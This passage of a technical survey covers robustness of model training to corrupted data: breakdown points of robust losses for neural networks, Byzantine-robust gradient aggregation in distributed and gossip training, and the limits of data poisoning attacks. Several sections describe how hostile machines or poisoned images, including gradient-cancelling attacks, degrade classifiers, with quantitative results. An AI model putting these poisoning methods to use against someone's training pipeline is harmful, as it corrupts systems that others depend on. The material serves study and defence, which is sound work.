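Werner, whose 2022 study appeared in its final form in 2024, keeps the weights as the criterion but follows them through the whole of training. If θ⁽ᵏ⁾ stands for the weights after k passes through the data, the breakdown point is

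min { m/n : sup ‖θ⁽ᵏ⁾‖ = ∞ }

where the supremum runs over all ways to corrupt m points and over all k.

The definition includes k because of gradient clipping, a common safeguard that caps the length of every update. If no update can be longer than c, then 1,000 updates move the weights by at most 1,000c, whatever the data. A network trained with gradient clipping and early stopping therefore never breaks down by design, although Werner remarks that it can be highly non-robust. Any algorithm stopped right after choosing its starting values would also never break down. Letting k grow without limit removes this artificial robustness.

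Under this definition, one corrupted output is enough to break a network trained with the squared loss. Werner extends the result to the Huber loss and to clipped gradients, arguing that the outlier contributes a gradient of constant size in every pass until the weights diverge. This argument leaves out the clean points, whose gradients oppose the outlier's. A network that can adjust only the intercept of its last layer estimates the centre of the outputs, and the Huber loss has a breakdown point of one half in that case. Werner's conclusion does hold for a network flexible enough to pass through every point, because the best fit goes through the outlier however far away it lies.

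Werner obtains a higher breakdown point, (n − h + 1)/n, by trimming the gradients so that each update averages only the h smallest of the n. Trimming 250 of 1,000 gradients protects against 250 corrupted outputs if those outputs stay fixed during training. An adversary who controls half of the data and can change it between passes could keep the corrupted outputs slightly above the current predictions. Their gradients would then be among the smallest, so a rule that trims half of the gradients would discard the clean points, and the corrupted ones would gradually raise the network's predictions.

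When inputs are corrupted, the breakdown point has no general value because it depends on the network's architecture and random starting weights. For example, a neuron of the form max(0, wx + b) with a negative w returns zero for a huge positive x, so the outlier has no effect on it at first. Later updates may turn w positive, and the outlier then affects the neuron's output.

Werner also simulated 23,328 configurations, with 100 datasets for each. The training sets had between 150 and 1,000 points. Corruption affected 10%, 25% or 40% of the outputs, the inputs or the individual entries in the data table, and the corrupted values lay around 10, 100 or 1,000. The networks ranged from two hidden layers of two neurons each to ten layers of five. Werner compared six losses: the squared loss, the Huber loss, Tukey's biweight, and the squared loss after trimming the worst 10%, 25% or 50% of points.

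On clean data, the Huber loss did best. Its test error was significantly lower than each alternative's in 37% to 61% of the comparisons and significantly higher in at most 9%. Under heavy contamination, trimming half of the points was among the most reliable choices. In some settings, the squared loss had test errors more than a million times as large as those of the robust losses. Trimming 25% did not always protect against 25% corruption. Neurons with bounded output limited the harm from corrupted inputs but not from corrupted outputs.

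Werner counted the runs in which training failed to converge as a stand-in for breakdown, but this was a poor measure. Deep networks with the squared loss sometimes converged more often on contaminated data than on clean data, and then made very large test errors, which Werner attributes to overfitting. Some networks with the biweight loss "converged" after one or two passes because every point lay so far from the fit that its gradient was zero. Rescaling the outputs to lie between 0 and 1 before training prevented corrupted outputs from causing unlimited error, but contamination still made the predictions significantly worse.

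### Networks that fit every point

Robust regression relies on a conflict between data points. A plane through the outliers misses the clean points, and a bounded loss settles the conflict in favour of the majority. A network with more weights than data points may face no such conflict, since it can often pass through all the points at once, clean and corrupted. This is called interpolation. Every residual is then zero, and so is the total loss:

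Σ ρ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) = 0

A network that interpolates the training data has a total loss of zero under the squared, absolute, Huber and biweight losses. No total can be lower, so this network is a best fit under all of them. If an adversary moves one output to a million, the best fit moves with it, so a single corrupted point causes breakdown. With a trimmed loss, a network that ignores the outliers can also reach a total of zero, but the loss does not favor it over the interpolating network.

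Other robust ways of combining the losses have the same limitation. *DeepMoM* (Huang and Lederer, 2021) splits the data into blocks, compares two networks by their average loss on each block, and updates the weights from the median block, so that a few bad blocks have no effect. On 2,597 tissue samples from seven types of cancer, this method identified the type correctly in 91.5% of cases, compared with 78.1% for standard training. An interpolating network is still a best fit, though, because it has zero loss on every block.

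Okuno and Yagishita demonstrated the effect with 100 points on a square grid. The target was a ring-shaped ridge of height 1, and they moved three outputs to about 5. The network had three hidden layers of 100 neurons, or 20,601 weights. Its mean squared test error was 1.03 with the Huber loss and 0.41 with the biweight. A flat plane fitted with the Huber loss had an error of 0.13, although no plane can represent a ring. The network errors are averages over only five runs, and they varied widely between runs.

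The damage was mostly local. In a similar experiment with a trimmed loss, the network was accurate away from the outliers and had sharp peaks near them. A single outlier can tilt an entire fitted line, whereas a flexible network can fit the outlier by changing only nearby predictions. If three peaks of height 5 each cover 1% of the input area, they add 0.03 × 25 = 0.75 to the mean squared error. Peaks half as wide add a quarter of that. A network's largest error can therefore grow without limit, while its average error depends on how narrow the peaks are. Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy large models lose.

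### A penalty on roughness

Okuno and Yagishita remove the peaks by charging for them. They measure the roughness C(f) of a function by the size of its derivatives over the whole input region. One version takes the average of the squared second derivatives, which is zero for a plane and large for a function with sharp peaks. Training then minimises

(1/2n) · (r²₍₁₎ + … + r²₍ₕ₎) + λC(f)

The first term is the least trimmed squares criterion. The functional breakdown point is the smallest share of replaced points that can make the roughness of the fitted function infinite. It is provably at least (n − h + 1)/n.

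The proof is short. Suppose that an adversary has replaced at most n − h points, so that at least h clean ones remain. Compare the best network f̂ with the zero function, which a network computes when all the weights in its last layer are zero. The zero function has no roughness, and its residuals at the clean points are simply the clean outputs yᵢ. Since the criterion counts only the h smallest squared residuals, their sum cannot exceed the sum over any h clean points. The total for the zero function is therefore at most

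M = (1/2n) Σ yᵢ²

where the sum runs over all n original outputs. The best network has a total no higher than this, and neither of its two terms can be negative, so

C(f̂) ≤ M/λ

M depends only on the clean data, so no choice of corrupted points can raise the roughness above this limit. Okuno and Yagishita's own proof uses an arbitrary fixed network in place of the zero function.

The limit on the roughness is finite but can be large. In one of their experiments, the target was the wave pattern sin(2x₁)cos(2x₂), with noise of standard deviation 0.2 and λ = 0.001. This makes M about 0.145 and the limit about 145. The true function has a roughness of 4, and a bell-shaped peak of height 5 and standard deviation 0.3 has a roughness of about 17. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fit with peaks at all three outliers, which is the failure that the penalty should prevent. The guaranteed breakdown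 point is the same for every positive λ, even though the limit rises to 145 million when λ is one billionth.

The fitted function has no peaks in this experiment because three of them would add about 0.05 to the total, while trimming the three outliers adds nothing. Okuno and Yagishita found that both parts of the method were necessary. The mean squared test error was 0.187 with trimming alone, 0.356 with the penalty alone and 0.064 with both. In a test on fuel consumption data for 398 cars, they shifted 5% of the training outputs by two standard deviations. Four versions of their method had errors between 0.21 and 0.23, compared with 0.75 to 1.13 for the other robust networks. On a dataset about liver disorders, a competing method that repeatedly excludes the worst-fitting points did better, with an error of 1.15 compared with 1.55 for their best version.

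Low roughness does not imply accuracy either, because a constant function has no roughness, whatever the constant. If n = 100 and h = 10, which the theorem permits, the guaranteed breakdown point is 91%. An adversary needs only ten points, all with an output of one million. The constant function f(x) = 1,000,000 fits those ten points exactly, so its total is zero and it is the best fit. Every prediction is then one million, but by the definition the network has not broken down.

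The shift argument's limit of one half still applies to the predictions, because adding a constant to every output adds the same constant to the fitted function. It does not apply to the roughness, which a shift leaves unchanged. With h above n/2, the h points that count always include clean ones if the adversary replaces at most n − h points. Okuno and Yagishita used h = 90 for 100 points, which keeps the fit close to most of the clean data but guarantees a breakdown point of only 11%.

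The guarantee also assumes that training finds the exact minimum. To avoid sorting the residuals at every step, their algorithm gives each data point an auxiliary variable that can absorb its residual, without penalty for n − h of the points. They prove that this algorithm approaches places where the gradient is essentially zero, which may be local minima.

### The β-divergence and the 50% result

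Ghosh and Jana change the loss instead of adding a penalty. They derive it from the β-divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and apart from constants, they minimise the average of

σ^(−β) · { 1/√(1 + β) − ((1 + β)/β) · exp(−βrᵢ²/(2σ²)) }

over both the weights and σ. The pull of a point is proportional to r · exp(−βr²/(2σ²)), so it falls back towards zero as the residual grows. For a residual of 5σ, the exponential factor is 0.29 at β = 0.1, 0.024 at β = 0.3 and 0.000004 at β = 1. As β approaches zero, the method turns into least squares.

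They say that the network breaks down when its largest prediction at a training input goes to infinity, or when the estimate of σ does. In February 2026 they proved that the asymptotic breakdown point is 50% for every β above 0 and up to 1, and 0 for least squares. Their definition considers only corrupted shares of up to 50%, so no method could score higher. The theorem has several conditions:

- The estimate is the global minimiser of the expected loss. The algorithm provably reaches only stationary points, where the gradient is zero.
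- The corrupted outputs drift to infinity and eventually leave every bounded interval. The inputs stay clean, and the same share of outputs is corrupt at every input.
- The model is correct, so the network can represent the true function and the clean noise has the assumed distribution.
- Two sets of weights give the same predictions only if a known symmetry, such as swapping neurons, turns one into the other. A network with a surplus neuron violates this, because the neuron's incoming weights can take any value once its outgoing weight is zero.

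The expected loss also does not account for interpolation, because it is defined over a whole distribution of outputs for each input. At least half of those outputs are clean, so the network cannot fit the corrupted ones without missing the clean ones. A real dataset usually has one output per input, either clean or corrupted. If the network can interpolate, it reaches the lowest possible loss on that dataset by passing through every point, with σ at the smallest value allowed. One corrupted output is then enough to send a prediction to infinity, even though the asymptotic breakdown point is 50%.

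Ghosh and Jana tested the method on seven functions, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each. One was a rapidly oscillating curve, which they sampled at 800 points with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The corrupted points had noise with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test data, of which 0.01 is due to unavoidable noise.

| Training loss | No corruption | 10% | 20% | 30% |
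|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.013 | 0.070 | 0.201 | 0.410 |
| Absolute loss | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| Huber | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.067 |
| Biweight | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.116 | 0.315 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| β = 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The error at β = 0.3 hardly rose, even though the network had 10,351 weights, probably enough to fit all 800 points exactly. A robust loss can therefore help a large network, at least when training starts from a fit that ignores the outliers, because points many σ from the current fit have almost no influence on training. The theorem assumes a global minimiser, but on a finite dataset the good result probably depends on training not reaching one.

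With β = 0.1 the network failed at 20% corruption, although its breakdown point is also 50%. This could happen even if training found the minimum of the loss. One can calculate the expected loss directly from the mixture of clean and corrupted noise. At 10% corruption, its minimum lies near the true curve. At 20%, the minimum lies about 0.28 above the curve, and σ is about 0.8 instead of 0.1, so large that an error of 2 no longer counts as unusual. The resulting test error would be about 0.09 at 20% corruption and 0.27 at 30%, not far below the measured 0.116 and 0.315. The breakdown theorem describes outliers that drift to infinity, so it does not apply to these corrupted outputs, which lie about 20 noise standard deviations from the curve.

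In another experiment, Ghosh and Jana also corrupted the inputs, a case the theorem does not cover. At 30% corruption, the test error was 0.230 for least squares, 0.220 for the absolute loss, 0.013 for the biweight and 0.008 for β = 0.3. With β = 0.1, the error was 0.005 at 20% corruption and 0.091 at 30%.

Since every β between 0 and 1 has the same breakdown point, the theorem can't be used to choose between them. The choice matters even when no artificial corruption is added. On concrete strength data, the prediction error after trimming the worst 20% was 14.0 for least squares, 10.9 for β = 0.5 and 13.9 for β = 1. Ghosh and Jana recommend choosing β by cross-validation, which tests each value on data held back from training. They also recommend trimming the largest errors, because the held-back data may be corrupted too.

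## Robust averaging of gradients in distributed training

A robust loss gives no firm guarantee for a network that can fit every point, but robust statistics can also be applied to the gradients in distributed training. Many machines each compute a gradient, and a server averages the gradients before updating the weights. The server is estimating the mean of a list of vectors, some of which may be corrupt, so the classical breakdown point applies without a new definition.

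### One hostile machine

At each step the server sends the current weights θₜ to n machines. Machine i computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on its own data and returns it, and the server updates the weights:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η·F(g₁, …, gₙ)

Here η is the learning rate and F is the rule that combines the gradients, normally the plain average. This arrangement spreads the work and lets the machines' owners keep their data to themselves. Suppose m of the n machines may return anything, because of a fault or because an adversary controls them. Researchers call such machines Byzantine, a term from a 1982 paper on unreliable computers. The corrupted share is ε = m/n.

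A single hostile machine can make the plain average equal any vector v by returning nv − S, where S is the sum of the other gradients. Blanchard and colleagues proved this in 2017 and proposed a rule called Krum to fix it. Krum scores each gradient by its average squared distance from the n − m gradients nearest to it (counting itself) and returns the gradient with the lowest score. A variant called MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring gradients. Practitioners prefer MultiKrum, but no one had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

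They measure a rule by its robustness coefficient:

κ = sup ‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ‖² / V

where ḡ is the mean of the honest gradients and V is their average squared distance from it. The supremum runs over all possible gradients and over every choice of which n − m machines are honest. No rule can have a κ below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at 10% hostile machines, 2 at 40% and infinite at 50%.

A small example shows where this limit comes from. Eight of ten machines return 0 and two return 1, and up to two of the ten may be hostile. If the machines returning 1 are hostile, the right answer is 0, and any sensible rule gives it because the other eight agree. But the machines returning 1 may be honest and have unusual data, while two of those returning 0 are hostile. The honest mean is then 0.25 and the honest variance 0.1875. The rule receives the same values in both cases, so it still returns 0,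 and its squared error is 0.0625, or one third of the variance. The formula gives the same ratio, 0.2/0.6.

For 100 machines of which 10 are hostile, the bounds that Bareilles and colleagues prove place κ between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum when it averages 90 gradients. Both ranges are well above the ideal 0.125, although neither rule breaks down as long as the hostile machines are a minority.

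### Errors that grow with the number of weights

The spread V is the sum of the variances of all d coordinates, one for each weight in the model. If every coordinate has variance 1, V equals d, so a rule with a finite κ can still have an error of √(κd).

Taking the median of each coordinate separately has this weakness, despite its breakdown point of one half. By the earlier calculation, 10% of hostile machines can shift the result by 0.14√d. The sampling error of the mean of n clean gradients is about √(d/n), so with 1,000 machines the shift is more than four times the sampling error, whatever the size of the model. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, does no better in the worst case. Diakonikolas and Kane give an error of order ε√d for it too, when all the outliers lie on the same side.

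Tukey proposed an estimator that avoids the factor √d by choosing a point that is reasonably central in every direction, not just along the coordinate axes. Its error is of order ε, which is the best possible for normal data. However, computing it is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm for it when d is large. For decades, no known estimator was both practical to compute and accurate in many dimensions.

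### Filtering

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced a method that combines the two. It relies on the fact that outliers can move the mean a long way only by pulling together, and that doing so leaves a trace in the variance. If a share ε of the points moves the mean by δ in some direction, those points must lie about δ/ε from the centre in that direction on average. They therefore add about

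ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance there. In the earlier example where 1% of the points moved the mean of 10,000 variables by one standard deviation, those points raise the variance along the direction of the shift from 1 to about 100.

The filter described by Diakonikolas and Kane works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the points, and find the direction in which the variance is largest.
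2. If that variance is about what clean data would have, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are several times as many points as clean data would have, and remove the points beyond it.
4. Start again with the remaining points.

The filter sometimes removes good points, but for normal data at least two thirds of the points it removes are outliers, so the data become cleaner with each round. Any outliers that remain at the end have little effect on the mean, because a share ε of the points that adds at most λ to the variance in any direction can shift the mean by only about √(ελ). At ε = 1% and λ = 0.1, that is about 0.03 standard deviations.

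For data with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution and a known covariance, the final error is of order ε√log(1/ε). If the only assumption is that the standard deviation in every direction is at most σ, the error is of order σ√ε. Neither bound depends on the dimension d. In the experiments of *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), the errors of all earlier methods rose with the dimension, while the filter's error was almost indistinguishable from sampling noise. According to the same paper, the original algorithms tolerated only a very small share of outliers, though that share did not depend on the dimension.

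Diakonikolas and Kane explain that any efficient robust estimator of a mean can be used in training to estimate the average gradient at each step. The obstacle for large networks is the amount of data the theorem requires, which under the weaker assumption is about d/ε points, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million weights and 1% corruption, that means 100 million gradients at every step. When there are far fewer machines than weights, even clean gradients vary by chance much more in some directions than in others, and the filter's guarantee no longer applies.

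Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse a rule that applies the same idea by exhaustive search. Among all groups of n − m gradients, it averages the one whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. With 100 machines, 10 of them hostile, there are about 17 trillion such groups, so the exact rule suits only small numbers of machines.

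### Machines with different data

The limit of one half can be reached when all honest machines draw their data from the same source. In practice, phones in Lisbon and Seoul hold different text, so their gradients differ even when both are honest. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) points out that nothing distinguishes a hostile machine from an honest one with an unusual loss.

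Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out what this does to the breakdown point. They describe the disagreement with two constants, G and B, such that at every setting of the weights

average of ‖∇Lᵢ − ∇L‖² ≤ G² + B²·‖∇L‖²

where Lᵢ is the loss of honest machine i, L is the average loss of the honest machines, and the average on the left runs over those machines. G allows a fixed amount of disagreement, and B allows disagreement that grows with the average gradient. Earlier theory set B to zero, which excludes even ordinary least squares. For example, if one machine has the gradient θ and another has the gradient 0, the gap between them grows without limit as θ moves away from zero.

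Their theorem assumes that L is smooth and strongly convex (its curvature has an upper limit and a positive lower limit μ) and that G is positive. Under these conditions, no algorithm can guarantee any finite error unless

ε < 1/(2 + B²)

The breakdown point is the classical one half when B = 0, one third when B = 1, one sixth when B = 2, and one eleventh when B = 3.

The case B = 1 can be checked by hand with thirty machines that train a single weight θ. Ten return the gradient θ, which moves the weight towards 0. Another ten return θ − z, which moves it towards z. The last ten always return 0 because their data contain no information about θ. If the machines returning θ − z are hostile, the average honest gradient is θ/2 and each honest machine differs from it by θ/2, so B = 1 and the right answer is 0. If the machines returning θ are hostile instead, B is again 1, but the right answer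 is z. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so it has no way to determine which answer is right, however large z is.

The shift argument also applies here, with the same correction as for a line through the origin when many observations have x = 0. A third of the machines carry no information about the weight, so the adversary needs to match only half of the rest.

The robustness coefficient κ leads to the same number. Far from the minimum, G hardly matters, and the squared error of the combined gradient is at most about κB²‖∇L‖². Each step is guaranteed to go downhill only if this squared error is smaller than ‖∇L‖², which requires κB² < 1. With the smallest possible κ, ε/(1 − 2ε), the condition becomes ε < 1/(2 + B²).

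Below the breakdown point, Allouah and colleagues prove that the loss a method can guarantee is above the minimum by at least

(G²/8μ) · ε / (1 − (2 + B²)ε)

For B = 1, the second factor is 0.14 at 10% hostile machines, 3 at 30% and 33 at 33%. As with the median's maximum bias, most of the increase comes shortly before breakdown. The best rules known match this error up to a constant, but no known rule has been proved to work up to the limit on ε.

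Allouah and colleagues tested four robust rules on handwritten digits, using ten honest machines, each with images of a single digit, and one to nine hostile machines. All four rules failed to converge once the hostile share exceeded one quarter. The theory that assumed B = 0 could not explain this. The new theorem can, but it doesn't predict the figure of one quarter, because B is hard to measure and the theorem covers the worst problem with a given B, so a particular model may tolerate a larger hostile share.

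B can also be large for reasons unrelated to hostile machines. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² need not exceed 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the greatest curvature of any honest machine's loss. If L_max is ten times μ, this bound allows B² to be as high as 19, which gives a breakdown point below 5%.

### Training without a server

In decentralised or "gossip" training, each machine repeatedly moves its weights towards those of its neighbours. A hostile machine can send different values to each neighbour, which it cannot do when it sends values only to a server. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, find that the breakdown point is one third if every machine is connected to every other, which matches a classical result about unreliable computers.

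Few real networks are fully connected, and then the hostile share alone does not settle the matter. Let b be the largest number of hostile neighbours that any honest machine has. Let μ₂ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network, a number that is small when cutting a few links would split the network in two. Gaucher and colleagues prove that no guarantee based on these two numbers is possible unless

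2b < μ₂

If 100 honest machines are all connected to each other, μ₂ is 100, so there must be fewer than 50 hostile machines, or less than one third of the total. If the same 100 machines form a ring, μ₂ is about 0.004, which rules out even one hostile neighbour. Adding honest neighbours may not help, because two dense groups with few links between them still have a small μ₂. Gaucher and colleagues' practical method requires 4b < μ₂, so in a fully connected network less than one fifth of the machines can be hostile.

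*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) argues that methods for sparse networks still require too many connections. The network must stay connected after losing any set of fewer than 2m machines. The guarantees also depend on where the hostile machines are in the network, which an operator cannot check without knowing which machines are hostile.

When machines combine rankings instead of weights, the error is bounded, so *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) replaces the single breakdown point with a function that gives, for each δ, the smallest share of corrupted votes that shifts the consensus by at least δ. Classification needed the same kind of function. When rankings are combined by gossip, resistance to corruption improves exponentially with the number of rounds.

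### Small biases over many steps

The breakdown point describes a single application of a rule, but training applies the rule thousands of times. Suppose hostile machines can add only a small bias β to the combined gradient, well short of breakdown, but add it in the same direction at every step. If the loss is flat in that direction, the true gradient does not counteract the bias, and after T steps with learning rate η the weight has moved by ηβT. With η = 0.01, β = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, it moves by 10. If the loss is instead μθ²/2, the true gradient grows as the weight θ moves away from the minimum and cancels the bias at a distance of β/μ, so for μ = 1 the weight moves at most 0.1.

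Boudou and colleagues bound how much a trained model can change when one honest example changes. The part of the bound due to hostile machines grows in proportion to the number of steps for convex losses, but does not depend on it for strongly convex losses. In gossip training, Gaucher and colleagues find that one round of their method always brings the honest machines closer to their original average, in mean squared distance. After several rounds, the machines agree more closely with one another, but the value they agree on may be further from that average than they were at the start.

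Tuning the optimiser does not remove the bias that arises when honest machines hold different data. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) studies a robust version of Muon, a training algorithm based on momentum, which averages gradients over time. Momentum reduces the random noise in the gradients, but the error bound keeps a term for the differences in data that no choice of step size or momentum removes on its own. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) proves a lower bound on this type of error, using an example of two honest machines whose gradients point in opposite directions.

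Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, show how much small biases can matter for a neural network. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, using MultiKrum set to tolerate 10% corrupted gradients. When 5% of the gradients were corrupted and pointed crudely in the wrong direction, accuracy reached 63%. When the same share of corrupted gradients stayed close to the honest ones, accuracy reached only 15%, compared with 10% for random guessing. With 1% of the gradients corrupted in this second way, accuracy was 42%. MultiKrum had not broken down in the classical sense, since its error at each step was still bounded by the spread of the honest gradients.

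### Corrupting data instead of gradients

An attacker who controls a machine can make it return any vector. An attacker who can only corrupt data is more restricted, because the machine still computes the gradient correctly, so the gradient has to be one that some data could produce. How much this restriction protects training depends on the model and on how much data each participant may supply.

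In some models, a wrong label can change the gradient by only a limited amount, so wrong labels cannot move the plain average arbitrarily far. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that, when only labels can be wrong and the machines' data differ enough, the plain average has an error of the best possible order. Robust rules do not always do as well, because they discount unusual gradients, and many honest gradients are unusual when the data differ greatly. If the adversary cannot send large gradients, the mean's breakdown point of 1/n is therefore a poor reason to replace it.

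Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, reach the opposite conclusion for a different setting. In their systems, each user trains a personal model, and a penalty ties it to a shared one. They prove that if corrupted gradients can drive the shared model to some target, then corrupted data can bring it as close to that target as one likes. The theorem has these conditions:

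- The loss of each user is convex, and the learning rate is constant.
- The corrupted gradients settle down to a limit during training.
- Any user who supplies enough honest data eventually obtains the personal model they want, whatever data the others supply.

The last condition makes the shared model vulnerable to corrupted data. If enough data can always determine a user's personal model, a hostile user can determine theirs too, and the penalty then lets that model influence the shared one. In linear regression with a squared penalty, a single data point is enough to do this, but its values must grow with the number of users and would be easy to spot. Achieving the same influence with points of ordinary size takes a number of points proportional to the square of the number of users.

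Farhadkhani and colleagues demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits with a simple linear classifier. One user with 2,000 invented examples steered the shared model despite ten honest users with 60,000 examples between them. Much of the weakness came from the squared penalty, which, like the squared loss, lets a personal model pull on the shared model in proportion to its distance from it. Replacing the squared distance with the unsquared distance caps the pull, and prevented the gradient version of the attack from taking over the model.

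The equivalence theorem does not cover deep networks, because many sets of weights give the same predictions and so the weights a user "wants" are not well defined. Farhadkhani and colleagues apply their theory only to the last layer of a network, with the other layers fixed. Boudou and colleagues add that the theorem concerns systems that combine gradients by plain averaging, so it does not establish what happens under robust rules.

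Bouaziz and colleagues tested whole networks against an adversary that added corrupted images to every batch, choosing them so that their gradients came as close as possible to a harmful one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the weights of a typical network, so an image whose gradient exactly matches the harmful one may not exist. The adversary knew the current weights and had a separate sample of similar data, but did not see the clean batch. They ran each setting four times.

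With plain averaging and the standard training algorithm, a 1% share of corrupted images made training diverge in three of the four runs. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first case in which data poisoning reduced a neural network to random guessing. The same share of corrupted gradients reduced accuracy to about 10% under every attack they tried. Under MultiKrum with a tolerance of 10%, a 5% share of corrupted images also reduced accuracy drastically.

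The result was much weaker in other settings. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each update, corrupted images mainly slowed training. Without corruption, the best accuracy was 67%, reached after four passes through the data. With 1% of images corrupted, it was 66%, reached after five or six passes. With 20% corrupted, the slowest case reached about 61% after 34 passes. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, were also harder to damage. Corrupted images that had to resemble real ones did less harm than unrestricted ones.

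The 1% figure is also not a breakdown point for an ordinary training set, because the adversary made new images at every step in response to the current weights. Someone who publishes corrupted data on the web has to choose it before training begins. The experiment tests only the effect of having to send data instead of gradients, and shows that this restriction alone is not a reliable defence.

Boudou and colleagues found a setting in which the two kinds of corruption differ provably. Both do similar harm to how well a model can fit the honest training data. On new data, however, corrupted gradients can do more. With a share ε of hostile machines, the extra sensitivity of the trained model to a single honest example is, up to constants,

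ε/(1 − ε) for corrupted data, and at least √(ε/(1 − 2ε)) for corrupted gradients

The second expression holds when at least one third of the machines are hostile. The values are 0.5 and 1 with 5 hostile machines out of 15, and 0.88 and 2.6 with 7. The effect of corrupted data stays bounded as the hostile share approaches one half, because the gradients still come from a smooth loss and the data cannot be adjusted in response to what the other machines send. In simulations with 15 machines, corrupted gradients also did more harm than corrupted data when the share was below one third, but it is not known whether the gap there is more than a constant factor.

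This difference gives a practical reason to force every machine to compute its gradient correctly. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a machine prove its gradient came from data it committed to beforehand, without revealing the data. An adversary could then corrupt only the data. The server would still need a robust rule, because the proof cannot establish that the data are genuine.

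## Performance across all inputs as the corrupted share grows

Most models are trained without trimmed losses or robust averaging. As more of their training data is corrupted, their performance on ordinary inputs could collapse at a critical share, as the median does at one half, or decline gradually from the first corrupted example. Experiments mostly show a gradual decline, although some measurements produce an apparent threshold.

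### Random errors and planted ones

In 2017 David Rolnick and co-authors added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one in a set of handwritten digits. About 99% of the training labels were then random, but the network still classified more than 90% of new digits correctly. This is because a hundred random labels include each of the ten digits about ten times, and the clean label adds one more for the correct digit. The correct label therefore stays the most common one at any share of random labels below 100%, and can be identified with enough data. An adversary who can choose the labels can make a wrong one the most common by giving it to just two copies of each clean image.

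In work first released in 2018, Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang added 3% of deliberately chosen poisoned data to two training sets. A spam filter's error rose from 3% to 24%, and a film-review classifier's error rose from 12% to 29%. Filters that remove anomalous points before training did not prevent this, because the poisoned points lay close together and so looked normal. However, both classifiers were linear, and attacks on neural networks were much less effective.

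### How much poison a chosen set of weights requires

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked whether such attacks were badly designed or faced a real limit. One of the strongest attacks used 3 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones and lowered an image classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Changing the classifier's weights directly, by up to half their size, lowered its accuracy by 21.7 points.

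They start from the weights w that an adversary wants and ask whether any poisoned data could make training end there. Training can end only where the average gradient over the whole dataset is zero:

(1 − ε)·g_clean(w) + ε·g_poison(w) = 0

For logistic regression, let u be a point's score times its label (+1 or −1), so that u is positive when the prediction is correct. Multiplying the gradient by w shows how the loss changes when all the weights grow in proportion. Each point contributes

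−u / (1 + eᵘ)

If w is a bad classifier, many clean points have a negative u, and larger weights would raise their loss. The average clean contribution, c, is then positive, and the poisoned points have to cancel it. But no point can contribute less than about −0.278, the value at u = 1.28. Scaling up the weights hardly changes a score close to zero, and a point with a very high score has almost no loss left to remove. With m poisoned points and n clean ones, cancelling c therefore requires

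m/n ≥ c / 0.278

This is a true threshold because the bound of −0.278 holds for every possible data point. Below the threshold, no poisoned dataset makes the gradient vanish at w, however much computing power the adversary has. Above it, such a dataset always exists for a two-class linear classifier with unrestricted inputs. For least squares, a single point's contribution has no lower limit, so the threshold is zero, which matches the method's breakdown point.

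Each set of weights has its own threshold, even when two sets make the same predictions. In the earlier example with classes centred on (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the best weights without an intercept are (2, 0). The weights (−2, 0) reverse every prediction and misclassify 84% of clean points. For them c = 2, so the adversary needs 7.2 poisoned points per clean one, or 88% of the final dataset. The weights (−0.01, 0) make the same predictions as (−2, 0), but their c is only about 0.005. Adding four poisoned points to 200 clean ones is then enough, if the poisoned points have positive labels and lie near (−128, 0).

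An adversary can use fewer poisoned points by placing them further away, unless the inputs have a limited range. If every poisoned input must lie between -3 and 3, reversing the weights takes at least one poisoned point for every three clean ones, or 25% of the data, whatever the size of the weights.

For neural networks, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the poisoned data must also cancel the gradients of the earlier layers. Lu and colleagues tested networks with an attack called gradient cancelling, which takes overwritten weights as the target and adjusts the pixels of poisoned images until their gradients cancel those of the clean data. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost after retraining, with the calculated threshold in brackets.

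| Model and images | Clean accuracy | 2.9% poisoned | 9.1% | 50% | At the threshold | Target weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.4% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 69.7 (53%) | 70.9 |
| Fully connected network, digits | 98.0% | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 19.1 (71%) | 20.0 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 99.1% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 (49%) | 24.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 20.0 (56%) | 21.7 |
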